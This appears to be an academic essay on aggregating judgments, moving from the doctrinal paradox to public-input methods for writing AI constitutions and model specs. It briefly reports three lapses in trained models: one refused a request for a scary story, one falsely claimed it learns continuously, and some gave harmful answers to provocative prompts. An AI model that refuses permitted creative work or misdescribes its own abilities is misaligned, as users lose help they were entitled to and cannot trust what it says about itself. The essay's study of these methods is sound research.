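Majority voting still gives consistent results for many combinations of views. For example, it does so if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the group is as consistent as she is. Ann, Ben and Cara can't form such a line, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

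Requiring a large majority also prevents contradictions if the threshold is high enough. With k questions, the threshold has to be more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, or more than two-thirds for three questions. Under this rule, the Court in *Hein* would have confirmed that the precedent was good law but left open whether it applied and whether the taxpayers could sue. But a court has to give the parties an answer, and so does a language model when somebody asks it for help.

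### Which procedure is more accurate?

Most of the debate is about two procedures that give up systematicity or completeness. In premise-based voting, people vote on the rule and on whether it covers the request, then deduce the verdict from those votes, so the model refuses the widow. In conclusion-based voting, people vote only on the verdict, so the model helps her.

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, compares their accuracy on the assumption that every question has a right answer. Suppose each of three people has a 60 percent chance of being right about the rule and a 60 percent chance of being right about whether it covers the request, and that all these judgments are independent. His model then gives these chances of reaching the right verdict:

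| The truth | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right and covers the request | 42% | 30% |
| Only one of these is true | 77% | 85% |
| Neither is true | 88% | 93% |

Conclusion-based voting does badly when the model should refuse, because a person usually has to be right on both questions to vote for refusal, and the chance of that is 36 percent. Adding people makes this worse. With 101 voters, premise-based voting would produce the correct refusal about 96 percent of the time, and conclusion-based voting almost never would. The problem goes away in large groups if each person is right more than about 71 percent of the time on each question, because each then has a better than even chance of being right on both.

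When the right verdict is that the model should help, conclusion-based voting is more accurate, but sometimes only because mistakes cancel out. Drawing on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, List shows that premise-based voting is always at least as likely to reach the right verdict for the right reasons.

These results depend heavily on independence. If the same people are right about both the rule and the request, the two procedures agree. The results also assume that people vote for what they think is true. De Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, consider voters who all want the right outcome and vote strategically to get it. Premise-based voting is still better, but in large groups the advantage is generally tiny, presumably because voters take into account how hard it is to get a majority to say yes to everything at once.

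If the aim is to find out what people value, accuracy is also a better standard for answers about who owns the account than for answers about the rule.

### Reasons and insincere votes

Conclusion-based voting can leave a group unable to give a reason for its decision. Suppose the model helps the widow, and then a man asks for help getting into his ex-wife's account. Ben voted to help the widow because he thought she owned the account, which doesn't apply to the man. Cara voted to help her because she thought the rule was too strict, which might apply to him. The vote doesn't show which of these reasons the model should follow when it answers him.

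The Supreme Court faced this difficulty in a 1998 case that Cohen discusses in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010). A law made a company that had left the coal business in 1965 pay for its former miners' health care. Five of the nine justices found the law unconstitutional, four because they thought it took the company's property without compensation and the fifth because it denied the company due process, in that justice's view. But a majority rejected each objection, so the law was unconstitutional even though, on a count of the justices' views, it violated neither the Takings Clause nor the Due Process Clause.

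Premise-based voting supplies reasons that a majority accepts, which is why supporters of deliberative democracy tend to prefer it. But it can produce a result that hardly anyone wants. The three workers, for example, would lose a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) connects conclusion-based voting with Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, since the members keep their reasons to themselves. That may be enough for neighbours deciding about a single site, but a court or a company that has to treat later cases alike also needs reasons that a majority accepts.

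Premise-based voting also gives people an incentive to lie. If everyone votes honestly, the model refuses the widow. Ben can prevent this by pretending to reject the rule, and Cara can prevent it by pretending that the rule doesn't cover the request. In conclusion-based voting, neither could gain by voting against the verdict they want. Dietrich and List show that premise-based voting gives people no reason to lie if they care about the group's answers on the premises rather than the outcome. If they care only about the outcome, both procedures should produce the same verdict, but the reasons on record may be false. If Ben and Cara both vote against both premises to be safe, the group will officially reject two statements that most of its members believe.

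A respondent in a large survey has little reason to do this, because her answer hardly affects the result and she may not know how the researchers will use it. The risk is greater in a small panel whose members can guess each other's views.

### How often does it happen?

If all four combinations of answers to the two questions are equally common, three people chosen at random will produce the conflict 6 times in 64, or about 9 percent of the time. In larger groups, List finds that the chance depends on small differences in what people think:

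| Accept both premises | Accept only one, for each premise | Accept neither | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 55% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 16% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, 55 percent of people accept each premise but only 30 percent accept both, so the conflict will almost certainly appear in a large survey. Majorities of 55 percent are common in opinion polls. But the calculations only show what would happen if views were distributed in these ways, and nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

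The best real evidence comes from courts, but few examples are known. Cohen writes that scholars had found roughly twenty in the Supreme Court's history, and he adds eleven that involve precedents. Friedman and Weymark looked for more examples involving precedents in 19 cases from 2010 to 2018 in which no opinion had majority support. They found one plausible example, which depends on how one reads a single justice's opinion.

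The true number is probably higher, because justices vote on the outcome, and a justice who rejects a claim on one ground doesn't have to give a view on the others. Friedman and Weymark describe a 1989 case in which Justice Scalia's silence on one issue may have concealed a conflict. If he had revealed his likely view in private discussion, other justices might have changed their votes.

### Who picks the procedure?

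A chair who knows how Ann, Ben and Cara will answer can decide the widow's case by choosing the voting procedure. The model will refuse if they vote separately on the rule and the request, and help if they vote once on the verdict.

Even with a fixed procedure, someone can change the result by deciding which questions are open. Suppose the group votes only on the verdict and treats the rule as settled. Cara thinks the rule covers the request, so she has to vote with Ann to refuse. If someone asks whether the rule is a good one, Cara can vote to help, and the verdict changes even though most of the group still supports the rule. Cohen advises lawyers to use this tactic. A lawyer who asks the Supreme Court to overturn a precedent may win by persuading one justice, even if the other eight want to keep it.

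A group can also keep the verdict and give up the rule instead. Most members think the rule covers the request and most would help the widow, so they could conclude that the rule is wrong. Premise-based voting prevents this by treating the rule as a premise, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which statements should be premises. Someone who trusts verdicts more than principles would have good reason to object to treating the rule as one.

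Kornhauser and Sager think neither procedure is always better. They want judges who face the paradox to discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use, considering, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. But by then the judges know which verdict each procedure would produce. Ben and Cara both want to help the widow, so they would presumably choose to vote on the verdict, and the metavote would split the same way as the vote on the verdict itself.

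Experiments suggest that outcomes influence people's choice of procedure. For *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people about seven administrators who were deciding whether to move an employee to a new job. A majority thought she met the first requirement and a majority thought she met the second, but only two administrators thought she met both. When everybody wanted the job, about half of the participants preferred a separate vote on each requirement, which would give it to her. When nobody wanted it, 35 to 42 percent did. On average, participants found a single vote on the move simpler, and those who did were more likely to favour it.

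In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), Bonnefon gave 260 people two versions of a problem about evaluating an employee. In one, a majority of evaluators thought the employee was competent and a majority thought he was motivated, but only a minority thought he was both. Sixty-one percent of participants followed the separate votes and concluded that he was both. The other version used "incompetent" and "unmotivated" with the same pattern of votes, and only 45 percent followed the separate votes. Everyone saw the favourable version first, so the order could have contributed to the difference. Still, few people seem to have a firm view about the right procedure, and many lean towards whichever is kinder to the employee.

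A group can reduce this problem by choosing its procedure before anyone knows the case, as towns can agree on siting rules before a developer names a site. A researcher can also ask everyone all three questions and publish how many people gave each combination of answers. Readers can then see whether the result depends on the procedure, and the organisation that acts on the survey has to defend the procedure it uses.

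## What public input on AI behaviour has produced, as principles and as verdicts

Ann, Ben and Cara each voted on a rule and also on what it meant for one request. AI developers who consult the public have usually asked for only one of these judgements. Some people have voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them, and others have ranked a model's responses without seeing the rules that their rankings might change. In both cases the other judgement came from elsewhere, usually from the developer's staff or another language model.

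### A constitution by public vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They told participants they were helping to pick rules for a chatbot.

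Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could add new ones after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

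To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers picked that cut-off so that the constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one.

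This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions the groups disagree on. The rejected statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution contains neither, so it gives a model no guidance when the answer to a user's question depends on that choice.

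Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides, because people mostly agreed. Their selection method can't explain all the agreement, since the median score for all 275 statements was 0.70. But many statements were hard to disagree with. After merging similar statements and rewriting the results as instructions, the researchers had 75 principles, including "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

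### What the trained model did

In constitutional training, a language model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. The developer then trains the final model on many such choices. The public therefore supplied only the principles in this experiment, while the verdicts came from a model. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and a baseline on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

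| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Test of language and knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings work like those of chess players, and a gap of 22 points means that people preferred the baseline about 53 percent of the time. (The paper's own table labels this score harmfulness, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

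The two models differed more on a test of social bias whose questions don't include enough information to answer them. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The public constitution had a principle about understanding people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had nothing so specific. Since only the constitutions differed, the public's principles probably caused the improvement.

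It is harder to tell whether the public model behaved as participants wanted. The researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles, so they wrote prompts to show how the two models differed. When asked for a very scary story about death, the baseline wrote one and the public model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". People who voted for that idea may have been imagining a chatbot that threatens its users rather than one that writes ghost stories on request.

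When asked in another prompt whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. The baseline replied, more accurately, that its training had fixed what it knew. The researchers link the public model's answer to a principle about learning from mistakes, but the public constitution also required the model to be as truthful as possible. These are single responses to prompts chosen to illustrate a contrast between the models, so they don't show how common such answers are.

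Huang and colleagues write that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to help them connect abstract principles with results. They also recognise that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. A participant who saw the refused story could have said whether that was what she meant by "scary".

### Who decides when principles conflict

Participants weren't asked how to trade one principle off against another, and the training method left this partly to chance. The method applies one principle at a time, so when honesty and kindness favour different responses, the choice depends on which principle comes up.

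Razeghi draws on *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often principles fail to settle such choices. The study used two datasets in which human raters had picked the better of two responses. Its principles were the 21 statements that Huang's team had written to start the voting. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which response in each pair fitted each principle better.

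Principles favoured different responses in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. In the rest, they agreed or favoured neither response. Even when the principles agreed, raters chose the opposite response 29 percent of the time in one dataset and 14 percent in the other, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters were not working from the 21 statements and may have had good reasons that the list left out, such as one response being clearer. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. The public had not approved the list, which includes the two opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good that participants later rejected. A list without such opposites might produce fewer conflicts.

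When principles conflicted, the raters' choices showed which mattered more to them. In the dataset about avoiding harm, raters tended to favour principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over those supporting helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle prevailed every time, as one would expect if raters treated them all as pro tanto, meaning that each counts but can be outweighed.

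A model trained on these choices may not learn the raters' priorities. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by the priority that raters and several models gave them, then counted the pairs of principles that each model ordered differently from the raters. The models trained to predict raters' choices differed on 14 to 21 percent of pairs. The language models trained with the help of those predictions differed on 44 to 71 percent, while a random order would differ on about half. The higher figures are limited evidence about how the language models write, because the researchers tested them by asking them to choose between two ready-made responses. A small model can be bad at that and still write responses that raters like.

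### Why so many exercises asked for principles

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the teams' reports and interviewed members of about half the teams. They found that most teams had asked for abstract principles.

The reasons were largely practical. OpenAI wanted online methods that could involve at least 500 people, and suggested a system based on Polis, which collects short statements. Constitutional training also needs a list of principles. One team said that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do.

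The exception was Case Law for AI Policy, a project at the University of Washington. Its participants chose between responses to a particular request, such as one from someone whose guest refuses to leave the apartment. Experts identified details that might change the right answer, such as which state the apartment was in or how long the guest had stayed, and a language model wrote new versions of the case with those details changed. This closely resembles Kamm's method on a larger scale. The team meant its cases to supplement written principles, but confirmed to Moats and Ganguly that developers could train a model on cases alone.

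The Meaning Alignment Institute derived principles from cases. It asked people what they would do in a scenario, and a chatbot kept asking why until they arrived at a value that people with different politics could share. Moats and Ganguly doubt that such values are much use. Republicans and Democrats might both say that the wisdom of elders is important, but this hardly helps a model answer everyday questions.

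Moats and Ganguly also object that asking people for principles means asking for solutions before they have said what the problems are. They tried an alternative with some teachers in Kolkata, who got ChatGPT to write quiz questions and then discussed the results. The researchers expected the teachers to mind examples that were too Western, but the teachers didn't see this as a barrier. One worried instead that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, students would learn to predict its questions. This was one small, informal group, and the teachers might have thought of the problem without trying the tool. Still, it would have been unlikely to come up in a vote on principles for AI.

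### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Even after trying things out, people may not know what a response will lead to, and this weakens their verdicts. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is judging responses to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, but she has no medical training and may pick a response that makes things worse. Her verdict would then combine a value with a mistaken prediction. The researchers therefore propose asking the public which outcomes it wants and asking experts which rules would bring them about.

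They tested this on three kinds of conversation about mental health, ranging from general questions to emergencies. About 300 Americans first considered examples and said what a chatbot should achieve, what it should avoid and what values it should respect. GPT-4 turned their most widely supported statements into objectives, seven mental health experts revised these, and about 300 more people voted on them. An objective needed the support of more than 75 percent overall and more than 66 percent of every demographic group. Between 96 and 98 percent supported each of the three final lists.

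With the experts' help, the researchers then produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation. One objective for emergencies was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. A matching rule was that the model should not give unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner."

Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. The rule's weight was the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. GPT-4o then rated how well a response followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the response received a weighted average:

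score = the sum of (weight × rating) over all the rules ÷ the sum of the weights

Suppose a response gets 1 on a rule with a weight of 0.6 and −0.5 on a rule with a weight of 0.2. Its score is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63.

Konya and colleagues compared these scores with experts' judgments of how well each of 65 responses served the objectives. The correlation was .84, which suggests that a language model can apply the rules much as experts would. The study doesn't show how a model trained on the scores would behave, because nobody trained one.

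The near-unanimous support for the objectives is less impressive, because few people would object to a chatbot helping someone in danger. People are more likely to disagree when two objectives compete. In non-urgent conversations, the public wanted users to feel hopeful but not to form a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. One of the rules forbids the model to promise that a recommendation will work, which favours accuracy over hope. How much hope to give up for accuracy is partly a question of values, which experts are no better placed than the public to answer. The public did rank the objectives, but the rules are weighted as if all the objectives mattered equally.

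### Ranking responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that relied mainly on verdicts. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the United States. Each person considered 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different responses. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the responses and wrote criteria of their own.

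OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. Participants did not read the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to it, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. Four responses make six pairs, so a typical participant would have differed from the model on about one pair.

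Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average over all the prompts gives little information about those subjects.

The 80 percent agreement is also weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems. The reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced how it applied the document. It might have ranked the responses much as participants did without reading the Spec. The researchers could check this by having the model rank the same responses without the document. If it still agreed with participants 80 percent of the time, the original comparison would show that the model had learned common preferences, but not that people agreed with the Spec.

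The document also leaves some rankings open. One of its statements is that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", but OpenAI accepts that people could interpret this in many ways and so rank the responses differently.

### From rankings to rules

The researchers tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Model Spec, focusing on the largest disagreements between participants and the reasoning model that ranked the responses. In the automated method, a second reasoning model studied the rankings and explanations and proposed changes. The first model then ranked the responses again under each new version of the Spec, and the researchers kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

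In the other method, a researcher read participants' answers and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to each change. In one conversation, this method picked up that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI hopes to consult many more people, but a researcher can't read millions of answers.

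With either method, many rules can fit the same rankings, just as many rules could fit the verdicts on late essays. If participants prefer a response that helps a user write a speech for a local election, a new rule might allow help with speeches, with all political writing, or with political writing only when the user is the candidate. Participants could have said which rule they meant, but the researchers never showed them the proposals. OpenAI says that to know for certain, it would have to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model.

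OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which already fitted the Spec's principles, from changes to the principles themselves. Its staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority.

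A company can have good reasons to reject a popular change. Someone who is happy for a model to write a persuasive message to one voter hasn't approved of a system that writes a different message to every voter in the country. The same company points out that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a model. Similarly, Ruth's support for ten government programmes didn't commit her to their total cost. But a researcher could have told participants about these risks and asked them to rank the responses again. Instead, the company's staff decided how much the risks mattered.

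### Combining rules and examples

The study's verdicts could affect OpenAI's models only after someone had turned them into principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company uses to train and evaluate its models. Many rules come with a sample request and examples of a better and a worse response. The examples help readers see how OpenAI interprets a rule, but they can't cover every request it might apply to.

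Cases also help OpenAI find gaps in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced an updated version and a plan to add difficult cases from real use to the prompts on which OpenAI tests its models. It also mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules.

The August study did not repeat that combination, which would have let participants correct the company's interpretation of their rankings. Someone who sees a proposed rule beside the responses it would produce can object that the rule goes too far. Anthropic's participants could have objected too if they had learned that a vote against scary responses might also rule out ghost stories.

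## What happens when the same people give both principles and verdicts on AI

A few studies have asked the same people what they want from AI in general and what they think of particular responses, so their answers can be compared. Other researchers have tried to combine both kinds of answer into one set of rules, but people may like a set of rules and still dislike what a model does when it follows them.

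### Stated priorities and ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses PRISM, the collection of rated conversations in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores. PRISM participants first rated how important seven attributes of a model's responses were to them, from 0 to 100. The attributes included safety, creativity and being factual. Each person then had about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The paper compares the priorities of 1,396 people with the scores they gave to 29,347 responses.

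Participants rated most attributes as very important. Helpfulness averaged 90 and being factual 89, though reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at which attributes each person rated above her own average. Someone who gave safety 95 and everything else 80, for example, counts as prioritising safety. The researchers left out anyone who gave every attribute the same score, because she had no relative priorities.

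If priorities guide ratings, people who prioritise safety should reward safer responses more than other people do. To test this, a researcher has to measure how safe each response is, and the result depended on how they did it:

| Measure of an attribute | Example for safety | Link with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | The number of caution phrases | 0.00 |
| A mix of twelve text features | The mix that best predicted how safe people said a response was | 0.33 |
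| Other people's view of the model | How safe other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The last column is an average over the seven attributes. Suppose two responses differ by one standard deviation in safety. A figure of 0.85 means that someone who ranks safety one standard deviation higher among her priorities will score them 0.85 points further apart.

The single features probably failed because they didn't measure what people meant. If a user asks whether she can mix bleach with another cleaner, "No, that makes a poisonous gas" is a very safe answer, although it contains none of the usual caveats. Participants did not find responses safer when they had more caution phrases, and hardly found them more factual when they had more numbers and names. So the figure of 0.00 is weak evidence that people ignore their own priorities.

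The figure of 0.85 is better evidence that people's priorities are reflected in their verdicts, but models that people found safe were usually also the ones they found helpful and creative, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes. People might simply have been rewarding good models. Chen and colleagues checked this by mismatching the attributes, for example by pairing a priority for safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The link fell from 0.93 for the correct pairs to −0.06 for the mismatched ones. People who prioritised an attribute therefore favoured models that others considered strong on that specific attribute.

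The effect is small, however. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average, and nobody had asked participants whether they cared about length. Poor measurement can explain most of the pattern. Another possible explanation, from construal level theory, is that people state priorities in terms of abstract qualities and so overlook concrete ones, but that theory has replicated badly.

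### Asking for shorter answers

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. They estimated a difference of 6.2 points between someone who always asked for shorter answers and someone who never asked for a change, enough to cancel the average reward for length. The difference was 3.5 points when they counted only requests from earlier conversations. Both figures are extrapolations because hardly anyone asks every time. The software rules for finding these requests also missed about four in five of them.

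People's priorities among the seven attributes did not predict their taste for length, but length was not one of the seven, so this result does not show that specific comments reveal more than general priorities. A participant who wanted short answers might have said so just as clearly if the survey had included "It is important that answers are brief". Chen and colleagues accept that a fair test would ask about the same quality both as a general priority and through comments on specific answers. "Keep it shorter" is also a narrow rule, and participants wrote it after reading some answers, so people may be better at stating useful principles once they have seen a few cases.

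Neither kind of answer helped much in predicting an individual's choices. A statistical model of what people like in general picked the preferred response in 65.8 percent of pairs, and adding personal information barely changed this:

| Addition to the general model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched with others' views of the models | +0.02 |
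| How the person had weighed text features in other conversations | −0.02 |
| Comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better general model with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points means getting about one more pair right in every 770.

Still, Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ a good deal in how much weight they give to length. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations are too few to tell who those people are. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of this size, the weights estimated from half of a simulated person's conversations hardly predicted the weights from the other half. Learning one person's values from her verdicts therefore requires many more verdicts. Yet in an earlier study that they cite, what 60 readers had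 said they liked was of limited use in predicting their choices, even though each reader judged 100 pairs of creative texts.

PRISM's participants were also judging models from late 2023, under a length cap, and the median response was 57 words. Someone who wanted longer answers then may find a current model's answers far too long, so the general preference for longer answers may not have lasted. The analysis is still a working paper.

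### Criteria for a single prompt

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 ranking study also rated criteria for judging responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses those criteria to find out why people preferred one response to another. For each prompt, participants scored six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Removing unusable entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

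These criteria are much narrower than the principles in a constitution. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to cite evidence from real pilot programs. Some criteria conflicted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive ratings both to avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it and to including relevant Islamic context. These ratings may have come from different people, because when a participant added a criterion, no one else rated it.

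The researchers also used a language model, with human review, to make a short list of up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, but this did not remove every conflict. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list for that prompt included both avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

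To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank responses to 140 of the prompts. About 30 percent had not taken part in the original study. For each prompt, they ranked the response that had originally come top, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers scored all three by the criteria. When one response scored higher than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the participants' overall ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

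The crowd is easier to predict than its members because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 70 percent of people prefer one and 30 percent the other. A perfect guide to the crowd would still be wrong about 30 percent of individual choices. A guide that is right about the crowd on 75 percent of pairs would predict individual choices this often:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

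If people split 70–30 on each pair, two people chosen at random would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The criteria, at 60 percent, would then predict a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. The 70–30 split is an assumption chosen to fit the published results, and the split must vary between real pairs.

More worryingly, the scores matched the crowd's ranking of the original responses on only 61 percent of pairs with the full list of criteria and 58 percent with the short one, although participants had written or rated the criteria just after ranking those responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the original responses covered a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made prediction easier, since they also found that larger score differences predicted people's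 choices better. The criteria may leave out much of what influenced the rankings. The later test may also have favoured the criteria, because the researchers had rewritten one of the three responses to satisfy them. The fairest comparison is between the two rewritten versions, but the 60 percent figure combines that comparison with the others.

People may also have thought of their criteria only after ranking the responses, to explain their choices. Psychologists have found that people will readily explain choices they never made. But the new participants had not seen the criteria and had no earlier ranking to justify, and they too preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria therefore can't be merely excuses for particular rankings.

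Hitzig and colleagues then scored five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On average the models met more than half of the criteria, and a version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. Developers could use the criteria to compare models in this way, but these results don't show what would happen if they trained a model on them. Training might just teach the model to write long answers that mention every item on the list.

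### Choosing between two models of oneself

When a person's rules and choices conflict, a researcher can ask her which represents her better. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that did this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Sending it to the neediest may be fairer, but it can mean a longer drive for the volunteer.

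Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part over a year. Each participant built two models of her views. For the first, she set explicit rules. For the second, she chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a computer used her choices to estimate what mattered to her. She then picked the model she thought represented her better. For each new donation, the participants' chosen models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule gave a recipient more points the higher each model placed it.

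This lets participants make the final decision about which kind of answer counts. It also gives them something concrete to inspect, which they wouldn't have if they had only stated a rule. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but that the way people built a model may have influenced the beliefs it captured. Someone who has just spent an hour setting rules may prefer the model that follows them. A stronger test would show participants each model's decisions on new donations, without identifying the model, and record which decisions they endorsed.

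Besides looking at whether people liked their own models, Lee and colleagues tried the combined system on past donations. It distributed them more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. This is evidence of how the system would allocate donations, although recipients might have responded differently if it had been running at the time.

### Turning verdicts into principles

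Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, derives principles from verdicts. A language model generates principles that might explain why a person preferred one of two responses. The method then groups similar principles and keeps the ones that best predict the whole set of choices.

Many principles can explain the same choice, so a principle guessed from a choice may be wrong. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer one says the two words are unfamiliar and asks for more context. The person who chose the longer response explained that the other one sounded dismissive, but a language model might infer from her choice that she likes detail.

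These Duke University researchers therefore developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses the reasons people write for their choices. A language model rewrites the reasons as general principles, groups them, summarises each group and keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. The method also includes what people say when asked directly how AI should behave. Nobody can test those statements against choices, so the method favours the groups whose statements were most alike. The final constitution had five principles from each source.

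Bell and colleagues included both sources because ordinary conversations rarely raise the issues that worry people most. They searched for related words in reasons from HelpSteer2, a dataset of people's choices between responses, and in PRISM participants' general statements:

| Theme | Reasons for choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a direct answer | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
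| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people wrote the two sets of answers, so the form of the question may not explain all of the difference. But someone comparing two explanations of a recipe has little reason to mention discrimination, even if she cares about it a great deal. Verdicts will miss such concerns unless a researcher deliberately includes rare and dangerous cases.

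The researchers showed 51 people the new constitution beside one from the inverse method. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both constitutions without seeing either as a whole. They agreed with the two sets of principles about equally (4.4 out of 5 for the new method and 4.6 for the inverse method) and rated the inverse method's principles as slightly fairer.

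The contrast comes from what is on the lists. All ten principles on the inverse method's list concerned the style or helpfulness of a response, for example "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". Few people would object to that principle by itself. Only someone who reads all ten will notice that none mentions false or harmful information. Voting on one statement at a time, as in Anthropic's public consultation, can't reveal this kind of omission.

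Unlike the old list, the new one also contained general statements, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasons improve a constitution. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness when explaining a preference chose the new list, and those subjects were far more common in the general statements. Bell and colleagues could separate the two effects by testing a third constitution based on choices and reasons alone.

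They also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and classified the responses themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of responses from the model with the new constitution and 37 percent from the other. The choice of constitution seemed to affect behaviour, presumably in a way most people would welcome. But the participants never judged the responses, because the researchers didn't want to expose them to unpleasant material. They could have asked participants about milder prompts, such as a request for a frightening story.

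### Using cases to correct rules

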